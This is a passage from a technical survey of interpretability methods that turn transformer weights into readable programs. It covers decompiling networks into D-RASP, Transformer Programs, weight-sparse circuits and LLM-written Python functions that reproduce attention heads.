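where the mean and variance are those of the entries of x, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation. The divisor, however, depends on the whole vector, so the layer norm of a sum is not the sum of the layer norms.

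The method therefore requires that replacing the divisor with a constant barely changes the network's outputs. The layer norm then becomes a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can make trained language models meet this condition with little loss in performance. They learn the constants for their own networks without fine-tuning, then check whether the outputs stay nearly the same. Most of the failures described below occur at this check.

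### Four selectors for one head

The target language is a dialect called D-RASP, for "decompiled RASP". Its two starting variables are one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. In token(i), the 1 marks the symbol at position i, and in pos(i) it marks the position itself. Select produces a score instead of a yes or no:

α(i, s) = v_q(i)ᵀ A v_k(s)

Here v_q is the variable at the query position i, v_k is the variable at the key position s, and A is a matrix that belongs to the program. A simpler form, α(i, s) = b v_k(s), ignores the query. Aggregate adds up one or more such scores and uses a softmax to turn them into weights:

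v(i) = Σ_{s≤i} a(i, s) w(s),  a(i, s) = exp(α₁(i, s) + … + α_p(i, s)) / Σ_{r≤i} exp(α₁(i, r) + … + α_p(i, r))

Consider a head in the first layer. The stream at position i starts as y(i) = E token(i) + P pos(i), where E contains a vector for each symbol and P a vector for each position. With query matrix Q and key matrix K, the head scores two positions as y(i)ᵀ Qᵀ K y(s). (The factor 1/√dₖ can go into Q.) Substituting for y gives

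(E token(i) + P pos(i))ᵀ Qᵀ K (E token(s) + P pos(s))

and multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Each has the form of a select:

| Query | Key | Matrix A |
|---|---|---|
| token | token | EᵀQᵀKE |
| token | pos | EᵀQᵀKP |
| pos | token | PᵀQᵀKE |
| pos | pos | PᵀQᵀKP |

These matrices are much easier to read than Q and K. Because token(i) and token(s) each contain a single 1, the first term is one entry of EᵀQᵀKE, in the row for the symbol at i and the column for the symbol at s. The part of this matrix that covers the 26 letters has 26 rows and 26 columns, whether the stream has 16 dimensions or 256. If the position-position matrix has large entries just below its diagonal, each position attends to the one before it.

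The head then averages the stream with these weights and multiplies the result by a value matrix V. Since y is a sum of two parts, the output is VE times an average of token plus VP times an average of pos. The program therefore has two aggregate lines for this head, each of which creates a new variable. The feed-forward layer becomes an element-wise operation on all the variables so far. At the end, each variable gets a "project" line that multiplies it by a matrix to score the possible next symbols, and the program adds up these scores.

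Later layers work the same way but start with more variables, one for every path through the network, such as "token, through head 2 of layer 1, then head 1 of layer 3". Huang and colleagues prove that the program computes the same function as the transformer if the layer norm condition holds exactly.

The program is also enormous. For a network with one layer and four heads, they count 56 lines: 16 selects, 8 aggregates, 10 element-wise operations (one for each variable the feed-forward layer reads), 20 projections, a bias and a final prediction. By their formula, each additional layer with four heads multiplies the number of variables by ten. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, so each of its heads needs 2,000 × 2,000 selects, and the four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines.

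### Cutting the program down

To make the program readable, Huang and colleagues delete whatever the outputs don't depend on and look for simple replacements for the rest.

1. **Prune connections between components.** Every connection gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts. Closing the gate replaces the sender's output with a learned constant vector, the same at every position, so that no information about the input gets through. Training minimizes the difference between the predictions of the original and pruned networks plus a penalty λ for every open gate. It also learns the constants for the layer norms.
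2. **Prune paths.** The surviving connections are few enough to expand into separate paths, which get gates of their own. At this stage the method also tries to split each feed-forward layer. It replaces a function of several variables, f(v₁, v₂), with a sum f₁(v₁) + f₂(v₂), where f₁ and f₂ are newly trained networks.
3. **Prune selects.** The method expands the attention scores into products like the four above and gates each one.
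4. **Replace element-wise operations.** A small library contains candidates such as "leave unchanged" and "put a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere". The method keeps a candidate if the program's predictions still agree with the network's on enough inputs.
5. **Replace matrices.** Another library contains named patterns. For example, `k==q` is the identity matrix, which selects equal symbols, and `k==q-1` selects the previous position. If no pattern fits, the method pushes the matrix entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

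Pruning in stages avoids writing out the 16 million lines. Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with different values of λ and pick the shortest program that is faithful enough.

They call a decompilation successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position scored during training. The test inputs are random strings of up to 150 symbols, although the networks were trained on strings of at most 50. This standard is demanding for tasks with long outputs. A program that agreed with the network on 99.9% of symbols, with independent errors, would match on only 86% of outputs that are 150 symbols long.

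The libraries cover 34% of the selects, 30% of the projections and 19% of the element-wise operations in the published programs. The rest remain tables of numbers or small neural networks, which a person has to interpret from heat maps and sample inputs. The replacements can also reduce accuracy. The match fell from 94% to 86% for one counting program and from 92% to 80% for a program that handles three interleaved strings, so the printed versions of both miss the 90% standard that their pruned versions met.

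### Three extracted programs

The first task is to name the most frequent letter in a string. A one-layer and a four-layer network, with 56 and 16,201,616 lines respectively, both came down to these three lines (shown here without a special rule for markers):

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means that there are no selects, so every position gets the same weight. For the string "aba", the network reads five tokens: a start marker, a, b, a and a separator, after which it must answer. At the separator, each token has a weight of 1/5:

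| | a | b | Start marker | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in a1 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Score as an answer | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |

The second line ignores the markers and scores each letter by its share multiplied by 10,000. The scores are 4,000 and 2,000, so the softmax gives "a" practically all the probability.

The second program copies a list of numbers in which none occurs twice. In condensed form it is

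```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

The first two lines store the previous token at every position. The next two find the position whose previous token equals the current one, and retrieve the token there. Suppose the input is 7, 4, 9 and a separator:

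| Current token | Where the previous token matches | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | special rule: go to the first number | 7 |
| 7 | at the 4 | 4 |
| 4 | at the 9 | 9 |
| 9 | at the separator | end marker, which the bias favours |

Researchers had already found this pair of operations, called an induction head, in language models and had predicted that transformers would use it for this task. The program also shows why the numbers must not repeat. If 7 occurred twice, two positions would match and a2 would be a mixture of the tokens at both.

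If numbers may repeat but pairs of neighbours may not, a network can match on the last two tokens instead of one. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network for this task at two points in its training when its accuracy was about the same. The earlier program uses one select for each of the two tokens and adds their scores. The later one builds a variable with an entry for every combination of three symbols and matches on that. Someone who tested only outputs would probably have missed this change in the network's internal method.

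The third program handles brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" for opening and "b" for closing. At each position, the network has to predict which symbols may come next. The first of the program's four lines computes the same equal-weight average as before, and the second applies an element-wise operation to it. The last two turn the result into a separate yes or no for each symbol.

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is that of a single symbol. After "aab", the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 1/2 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The difference between "a" and "b" is 1/4, which equals the start marker's share, so one bracket is open. After "aaaa", the difference is 4/5, or four times the start marker's share, so four brackets are open and another "a" would be too deep. Huang and colleagues describe the element-wise operation as three rules: "a" is allowed if the difference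 is less than four times the start marker's share, "b" if the difference is positive, and the end of the string if it is zero.

A finite automaton for this language would track the depth and change it by one with every symbol, whereas the transformer recounts the whole string at each position. Nothing in the library fitted the second line, which is still a neural network, so the three rules are a human interpretation of sample inputs and outputs.

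Trained networks don't always implement the program a person would write. Lindner and colleagues compiled a sorting program that counts how many numbers are smaller than each number and moves it to the position given by that count. The program decompiled from the trained sorting network instead outputs one number at a time, each the smallest number larger than the one before.

### Why long inputs matter

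Huang and colleagues expected success only with networks that show length generalization, which means staying correct on inputs longer than any in training. This expectation comes from earlier work on RASP by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), who conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length. The solution must be simple, meaning that it can be written in a restricted version of RASP. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs.

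The conjecture rests on the idea that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data. A program that searches for a matching token works at any length, so a network that learned it from short strings should handle long ones too. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues agreed with the conjecture. They also used it to get networks to generalize on parity and addition, by changing the input format and letting the network write out intermediate steps. But they stressed that the conjecture concerns only what networks do, and did not claim that the weights resemble a compiled program.

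Later work made the prediction more exact with C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that in an idealized model of training, transformers generalize to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) notes that parity has no such program. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding which regular languages have one, and its results predicted whether transformers would generalize to longer inputs for all the languages tested.

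The guarantee gives little indication of how much training is enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP in general, the length of training strings a network may need grows faster than any computable function. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points to a family of parity-like languages that all have C-RASP programs, which seems to contradict experience with transformers. One explanation is that transformers would generalize on these languages only after training on an extremely large sample.

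All of this links tasks to behaviour. Huang and colleagues add evidence about what is inside the networks.

### Which networks decompiled

They trained networks with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. For each task they kept the network that did best on strings of 51 to 150 symbols, along with some others for comparison.

| | Generalized to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
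|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a program were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The comparison networks for the algorithmic tasks also followed the pattern. When two networks for the same task differed in length generalization, only the one that generalized could be decompiled.

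A successful decompilation is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a program fitted to outputs, because the method starts from an exact rewriting of the weights and every variable in the final program corresponds to a known path through the network. Runs with different values of λ also tend to keep similar sets of connections. For 17 of 21 networks, every sufficiently faithful run kept a set that contained the published one or was contained in it.

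Still, pruning is a search for a set of paths sufficient to reproduce the outputs. If a network does the same job in two ways at once, pruning may delete one, and the program will then describe only part of what the network does. The newly trained feed-forward functions, learned constants and adjusted matrices move the program further from the original weights. The 90% figure measures only a behavioural match.

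### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues treat a failure to decompile as evidence about the network. They argue that a network that breaks down on long inputs probably relies on a tangle of heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. In a supporting test, they kept the original layer norms and only pruned connections. Most of the networks that had failed the layer norm condition still needed many of their connections to reach a 90% match.

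They also acknowledge that the method could miss a short program if the layer norms can't be made linear or a feed-forward layer can't be split. They consider this uncommon, but their results on formal languages suggest otherwise. Five of the 14 networks that generalized failed the layer norm condition, and all five had scored 100% at every length tested.

One of these languages consists of strings over 0, 1 and 2 whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. It has no C-RASP program, so the failure to decompile its network agrees with the theory. The network's perfect score may only mean that the test strings were too easy. Another of the five, the bracket language with depth three, does have a short program. The networks for depths two, four and twelve all decompiled, and changing a 4 to a 3 in the depth-four program gives one for depth three. Either the depth-three network solves the task differently,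 or its solution depends on the layer norm in a way that D-RASP can't express. The failure to decompile this network is only weak evidence that it has no short program.

The choice of test strings also favours the reported pattern. Strings of 51 to 150 symbols make up about two thirds of the range of lengths. On these, a program for a network that doesn't generalize has to reproduce the network's mistakes, which may follow no simple rule even if its method for short strings does. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to length 50 and poor beyond length 100. When they decompiled the networks on strings of up to 50 symbols only, they succeeded with three. The other three still had a match of nearly zero once their layer norms were linear. The three successes show that a network can fail on long inputs and still have a short program for the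 inputs it handles well. These programs don't explain why the networks break down, because the layer norms begin to matter on longer strings and the programs no longer match there.

Copies of a network saved during training raise the same doubt. Late in training, the copying network was right on 99.2% of strings of 51 to 100 symbols and 81% of longer ones, yet it could not be decompiled. A network that copies strings twice as long as any it trained on probably already uses something close to the induction head program. A few hundred training steps may change the role of the layer norm more than they change the algorithm.

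Finally, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, with the same architecture and different random starting weights. They counted a network as generalizing if it was more than 90% accurate on strings of 101 to 150 symbols:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
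| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated symbol | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |

The link is imperfect, since at least three networks generalized but could not be decompiled, and at least three could be decompiled but did not generalize. Some of the latter may have come close to generalizing, because a network with 89% accuracy counts as a failure. When decompilation worked, the programs were often alike. The ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter used seven different sets of connections but all decompiled to the same program, because D-RASP programs don't specify which attention head performs each operation.

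Measuring how often the method misses a program requires networks that are known to contain one. Tracr can produce such networks, but they have no layer norms, so they would pass the check that causes most of the failures.

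## Training networks that can be read off as programs

Decompilation fails when part of a trained network has no counterpart in the target language, as happened with many layer norms. Restricting the network before training, so that whatever it learns is already a program, can avoid this. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricted a transformer in this way, using operations modelled on RASP.

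### How a Transformer Program works

The residual stream of a Transformer Program has a separate slot for each named variable. Each variable takes one of k values, which its slot stores as a one-hot vector of length k. The input provides two variables, the token and its position. Every attention head writes its result to a new slot, so nothing gets mixed or overwritten.

Each attention head depends on a few discrete choices: which variable serves as its query, which as its key and which as its value, and which key value matches each query value. For example, a head's matching rule might be "at position 5, look for position 4". The head copies the value from the nearest matching position, or from the first position if none matches. A second kind of head counts the matching positions. Feed-forward layers become lookup tables that take two variables as input and output a third. Finally, a linear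 classifier adds up a score for each possible answer, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

Training works by small adjustments, but a head must read either "token" or "position", with no option in between. The method therefore gives each option a score and lets the head read a mixture of them during training. It sets the mixture by adding random noise to the scores, dividing them by a temperature, and applying a softmax. Suppose two options score 1 and 0 after the noise is added. At the starting temperature of 3, the mixture is 58% of the first and 42% of the second. At the final temperature of 0.01, the first has practically all the weight. After training, the method keeps the highest-scoring option for each choice and prints the network as Python, with each matching rule written as a series of if statements.

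Friedman and colleagues first tried a toy task in which letters and numbers alternate and the network, given a letter, must output the number that followed it earlier. After "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. A network with two layers and one head per layer learned the task perfectly. Its two heads form an induction head, the same pair of operations that Huang and colleagues later decompiled from ordinary transformers.

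The Python program computes the same thing as the final network, slot by slot, so the mechanistic match that has to be shown by experiment for other methods holds here by construction. It holds only once every choice in the network has become discrete. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained one network to add one- or two-digit numbers. Partway through training, while its heads still read mixtures, the network got 90.50% of the sums completely right, while the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16%.

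### What training finds and what it misses

Friedman and colleagues trained programs for seven tasks on strings of at most 8 symbols, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. They counted how many individual output symbols were correct. Lee and colleagues trained 240 new networks per task and also counted how many whole answers were correct:

| Task | Correct symbols (Friedman and colleagues) | Correct symbols (Lee and colleagues) | Correct whole answers (Lee and colleagues) | Lines of code (Friedman and colleagues) |
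|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the string | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% | 713 |
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 160 |
| Count the distinct symbols that occur equally often | 98.40% | 98.41% | 97.45% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100% | 100% | 635 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% | 666 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.30% | 99.89% | 98.60% | 892 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% | 733 |

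All the accuracies are for the best network found, and the line counts are for Friedman and colleagues' programs after automatic pruning. On frequency ranking, a program gets most symbols right but five out of six answers wrong.

Even the perfect score for counting was misleading, because one of Lee and colleagues' programs returned 6 at every position when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that a head had correctly counted seven, but the classifier had no label for 7 because no training example had that answer. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. An ordinary network could have had the same fault, but its cause would have been much harder to find.

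The longer programs are less useful to a reader. Lee and colleagues examined two frequency-ranking programs, each with more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. They could trace single errors to their source but could not recover the ranking algorithm. Friedman and colleagues inspected a sorting program and found that it relied on various heuristics. For example, one head checks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling the later ones, and raises the score of the symbol if it finds it.

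The language can express much better programs than these. For example, a program with two layers of one head each can reverse a string of any length. The first head finds the end marker, which gives the length, a lookup table subtracts the current position from the length, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. Friedman and colleagues' best trained network for reversal used three layers with eight heads each. When they trained a network of the smaller size on strings of up to 16 symbols, it got only about 24% of symbols right.

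To find the source of the difficulty, they set parts of the hand-written solution in advance and trained the rest. The contents of the lookup table and the classifier always started with random values.

| What else training had to find | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Which variables the lookup table reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| Matching rule of the first head | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
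| Which variables the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Matching rule of the second head | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| Which variables the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |
| Everything | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |

Training could learn the subtraction but usually could not learn which position an attention head should attend to, even when everything around that head was already in place. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimization rather than the language. The problem gets worse as tasks get larger. With 16 possible symbols and strings of up to 16 symbols, the programs scored more than 50 percentage points below standard transformers in the worst case.

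Transformer Programs did better on some natural language. On a standard test of finding names in news articles, one had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer of similar size. One of the program's rules makes the label "location" more likely after a word from a group that includes "at" and "In". Both networks were tiny by current standards and started from word vectors that someone else had trained.

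Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to improve the training. As the temperature falls, their method shifts from the softmax to sparsemax, a similar function that can give options a weight of exactly zero. It also lets heads blend the matching rule with a continuous score, and adds position information to the counting heads. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, accuracy rose from 66.78% in their own run of the original method to 91.81% with the new one. However, Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for the original method. The random start may explain much of the difference between the two results for the original method, since Lee and colleagues' networks for the task got anywhere from 32.0% to 97.5% of whole answers right depending on it.

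The programs became shorter. One that sorts questions by topic shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, while its accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. But the code that Lai-Dang and colleagues print contains matching rules and no continuous scores. If the blending still affects the trained network, such a program is no longer an exact copy of it. Lee and colleagues tried their own implementation of the method on frequency ranking, where it averaged 65.0% of symbols correct, against 81.8% for the original.

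### Programs that calculate with real numbers

Transformer Programs represent every value as a category or a bounded count, which suits symbols better than physical quantities. The Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* instead uses a single real number for each variable. Each module adds its output to the list of variables, and lowering the temperature again fixes which variables each module reads.

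An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, so it acts as a pointer. All arithmetic before the final layer happens in small networks that each read two variables and output one. The final linear layer computes a weighted sum of all the variables.

Extraction treats the two kinds of module differently:

1. For each head, test two hypotheses on sample data. One is that the head always points a fixed number of positions back. The other is that it points to the largest or smallest of the last few values.
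2. For each small network, record inputs and outputs and run PySR to find a formula.
3. Drop variables that have very little weight in the final sum. Working backwards from those that remain, replace each variable with its pointer or formula until only inputs are left.

Some heads fit neither hypothesis, but in this benchmark they had no effect on the answer.

The researchers tested the method on 24 integer tasks from the MIPS benchmark and five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. The programs for the continuous tasks had errors below 0.01. On the integer tasks, 20 programs were perfect after rounding. These are the other four:

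| Task | Program accuracy | Program's mean squared error | Network's training loss | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a binary number by 3 | 0.67 | 0.220 | 0.220 | No |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 112 | 112 | No |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | 0.0210 | 0.0208 | No |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.0222 | 0.0249 | Yes |

The third column shows the published error squared. This value nearly equals the network's loss in every row, so the extraction probably lost very little accuracy, and the networks had failed to learn the tasks. The program that gets 2% of magnetic-field answers right may be a faithful copy of a network that is no more accurate.

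MIPS solved 21 of these 24 tasks, one more than the Discrete Transformer, but only about half of its full benchmark. The selection therefore favours tasks that MIPS could already solve.

Some tasks are also easier than they sound. For running totals and running parity, the Discrete Transformer receives its earlier answers as part of the input. Running parity then requires only the XOR of the last answer and the current bit, whereas Huang and colleagues' transformers had to compute it from the whole string. The program for running totals adds the last answer to the number nine positions back. This works only because every input list has ten numbers, so the program would fail on a list of eleven.

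### Expanding the parity program

One task asks for the parity of the last two bits. Call the current bit x and the previous one y. In condensed form, the extracted program is

```python
a = y                                        # first head
b = y                                        # second head
m = 3.57 * (a - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61    # small network
output = -0.56*m + 0.17*x + 0.10*b + 0.07*a
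```

Multiplying out the third line gives

m = 3.57xy − 1.46x − 1.46y − 0.01

and the final sum is then

output = (−2.00xy + 0.82x + 0.82y + 0.01) + 0.17x + 0.17y = 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01

Apart from rounding, this is x + y − 2xy, the formula for XOR from the first section. *Weights to Code* presents this simplified version as the result, and it is easier to check.

But the simplified formula computes the same function without showing the steps the network takes. In the network, two heads do the same job, and most of the contribution of x and y passes through m while the rest goes straight to the output. Someone who read the formula as a procedure would instead say that the network multiplies x by y, doubles the product and subtracts it from x + y.

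An interchange intervention can distinguish the extracted program from the supposed procedure. When both bits are 1, m is 0.63 and the product xy is 1. If we copy the intermediate value (m or xy) from that run into a run where both bits are 0, the extracted program outputs −0.56 × 0.63 = −0.35, but the supposed procedure outputs −2. The network must agree with the extracted program, up to rounding, because the network actually computes m and its last layer only adds.

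As with the formulas for the graph network, even the unsimplified line for m describes only the small network's outputs, not how it computes them. PySR's formula for bitwise "and", for example, divides by one of the bits minus 0.52, although a small network of this kind has no division operation.

### One task, two methods

The architecture can decide which algorithm a network learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally copies the previous number y with a head and computes

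max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers then trained a network without the small arithmetic networks. It also solved the task, but with a head that points directly to the larger of the two numbers and copies it.

A similar experiment used a simulated spring, whose position yₜ depends on the input xₜ through yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. Without access to the last two positions, the network learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. Both rules are correct, since using the first rule to replace yₜ₋₁ gives the second.

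This control helps a scientist who wants a law in a particular form, but it also weakens any inference from a constrained network to an ordinary one. A program read from a Discrete Transformer shows that the task has a solution of that form and that training can reach it. An ordinary transformer can both do the arithmetic and blend many positions, and it may find a maximum by either of these methods or by neither.

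### Removing most of the weights

A milder constraint limits the number of connections in a transformer without changing its operations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, so the network is less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

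Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they pruned a sparse model by replacing parts with their average values until only a small circuit remained. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model with the same overall accuracy. The circuits worked on their own, and removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance.

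In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. A neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. In RASP, this step would be one select and one aggregate. Researchers interpreted the circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. Only the pruning was automatic, so the method does not itself extract a program.

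A second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the full model did fail on longer lists. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues decompiled avoids the problem by comparing its average with the start marker's share, which shrinks at the same rate as the input gets longer.

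*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

Another option is to start with an algorithm and limit how far training can move the network away from it. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) set a network's initial weights so that it exactly computes certain statistics of an image's texture. They then fine-tune it on real images while controlling the total distance the weights move. They say the trained network "roughly retains" its original interpretation. A person has to supply the initial algorithm, so this approach can't reveal an unknown one.

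### From sparse models to dense ones

Sparse training is very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted. The value of the approach therefore depends heavily on whether sparse models can explain dense ones.

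Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, as expected from the sparse bracket circuit. This suggests they may use the same averaging method, but the evidence is only behavioural, and other methods could also fail on long lists.

The difference in circuit size is harder to interpret. Pruning removes whole neurons and channels, but a dense model may store a variable as a direction across many of them. The dense model could then use an equally simple algorithm, and its circuit would still look sixteen times larger because pruning has to keep all the neurons and channels that the variable is spread across.

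Gao and colleagues propose a more direct link between a sparse model and an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate each model's internal vectors into the other's before every attention and feed-forward layer. They penalize translation errors, and also train hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other to match the dense model's predictions. With good bridges, researchers could change a variable in the sparse model, translate that change into the dense model, and check whether the dense model responds as the sparse circuit predicts. They describe their results with bridges as preliminary.

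## Replacing attention heads in language models with Python functions

Another way to explain an existing language model is to leave it unchanged and describe one component at a time. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for attention heads in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. For each head, they had a second language model write a Python function that takes a text and returns the head's attention pattern. They then ran the original model with some of its patterns replaced by the functions' output.

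For a text of n tokens, an attention head's pattern is an n × n matrix A. Row i contains the weights the head gives to each token when it gathers information for token i, and every row sums to 1. In GPT-2 and other models where tokens can't attend to later tokens, the entries above the diagonal are zero.

### Writing the functions

The method has six steps:

1. Run the model on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and record the matrix A for every head.
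2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask a language model for a function that reproduces the matrix from the text alone. The function may use spaCy and NLTK, two libraries for analysing language.
4. Run the function and compare its matrices with the real ones, using a standard distance between probability distributions. A function that crashes gets the worst possible score.
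5. Show the language model the sentences on which its function did best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version does better on sentences held back for this purpose.
6. Once every head has a function, try the whole library on every head and give each head the function that fits it best.

Some patterns are easy to guess. In one sample sentence, a head in GPT-2's first layer gives "me" a weight of 0.999 on itself, "followed" 0.998 on itself, and so on for nearly every token. Other functions use grammar. This one, condensed and with comments added, comes from *ViewLLM*, a 2025 project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li that describes a forerunner of the method:

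```python
def dependencies(sentence, tokenizer):
    n = len(tokenizer([sentence]).input_ids[0])
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    for word in nlp(sentence):            # nlp is spaCy's parser
        for child in word.children:       # words that depend on it
            A[word.i + 1, child.i + 1] = 1
            A[child.i + 1, word.i + 1] = 1
    A[0, 0] = A[-1, 0] = 1                # start and end markers
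    return A / A.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
```

In "Lily ate cake", both nouns depend on the verb, so the function makes "Lily" and "cake" attend to "ate" and divides the attention from "ate" equally between the two nouns. It treats each word as one token, so a word split into two tokens would shift every later position. The 2026 method provides a helper that aligns tokens with words.

Hayes and colleagues worked with four models that have 1,664 attention heads in total. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote fewer than 4,000 candidate functions for about $150, or roughly nine cents per head.

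### The overlap score

To measure how well a function's matrix Â fits the real matrix A, Hayes and colleagues use intersection over union:

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Both sums run over all entries. Take a text of two tokens and a function that always attends to the first:

| Attention | Head | Function | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 to token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
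| Token 1 to token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 to token 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Token 2 to token 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The score is 1.6/2.4, or 67%, although the function put 80% of the weight (1.6 out of 2) in the right place. The score is always the stricter of these two numbers unless the fit is perfect or there is no overlap at all. Since every row sums to 1, a score of S means that a fraction 2S/(1 + S) of the weight is in the right place. These are the mean scores when each head has the best function in the library:

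| Model | Heads | Mean overlap score | Weight in the right place (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 82% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 85% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | 88% |

The fourth model, BERT-base, also has 144 heads, most of which scored low. BERT learned to fill in missing words, so its heads attend to tokens both before and after the current one. Hayes and colleagues think this makes its patterns more complex. BERT's heads can also distribute attention over more tokens. The third token of a 20-token sentence can attend to all 20 tokens in BERT but only the first three in GPT-2.

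The paper contains several totals and averages that are easy to mix up. The library has 1,664 functions, one written for each head and selected from a larger pool of candidates. Fewer are in use after the last step because heads can share a function. The score averages about 76% over all 1,520 heads in the table, while the paper's highest figure, 99%, can only describe the best-fitted heads. An appendix gives lower means for the best functions, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, which don't agree with the main results, perhaps because they come from a different set of functions or sentences. It seems safest to treat the scores as uncertain by several percentage points.

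Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because heads in larger models perform narrower tasks. But larger models usually also have more heads, which gives more functions to match each head against. The number of functions can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3B has slightly fewer heads than TinyLlama and a higher score. However, the appendix describes Llama-3B's matches as moderate and GPT-2's as more confident, which is hard to reconcile with the mean scores in the table.

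### Functions written for other heads

The appendix also compares each head's own function with the best one in the library:

| Model | Mean score, own function | Mean score, best function | Heads whose best function was their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46% | 61% | 4.2% |
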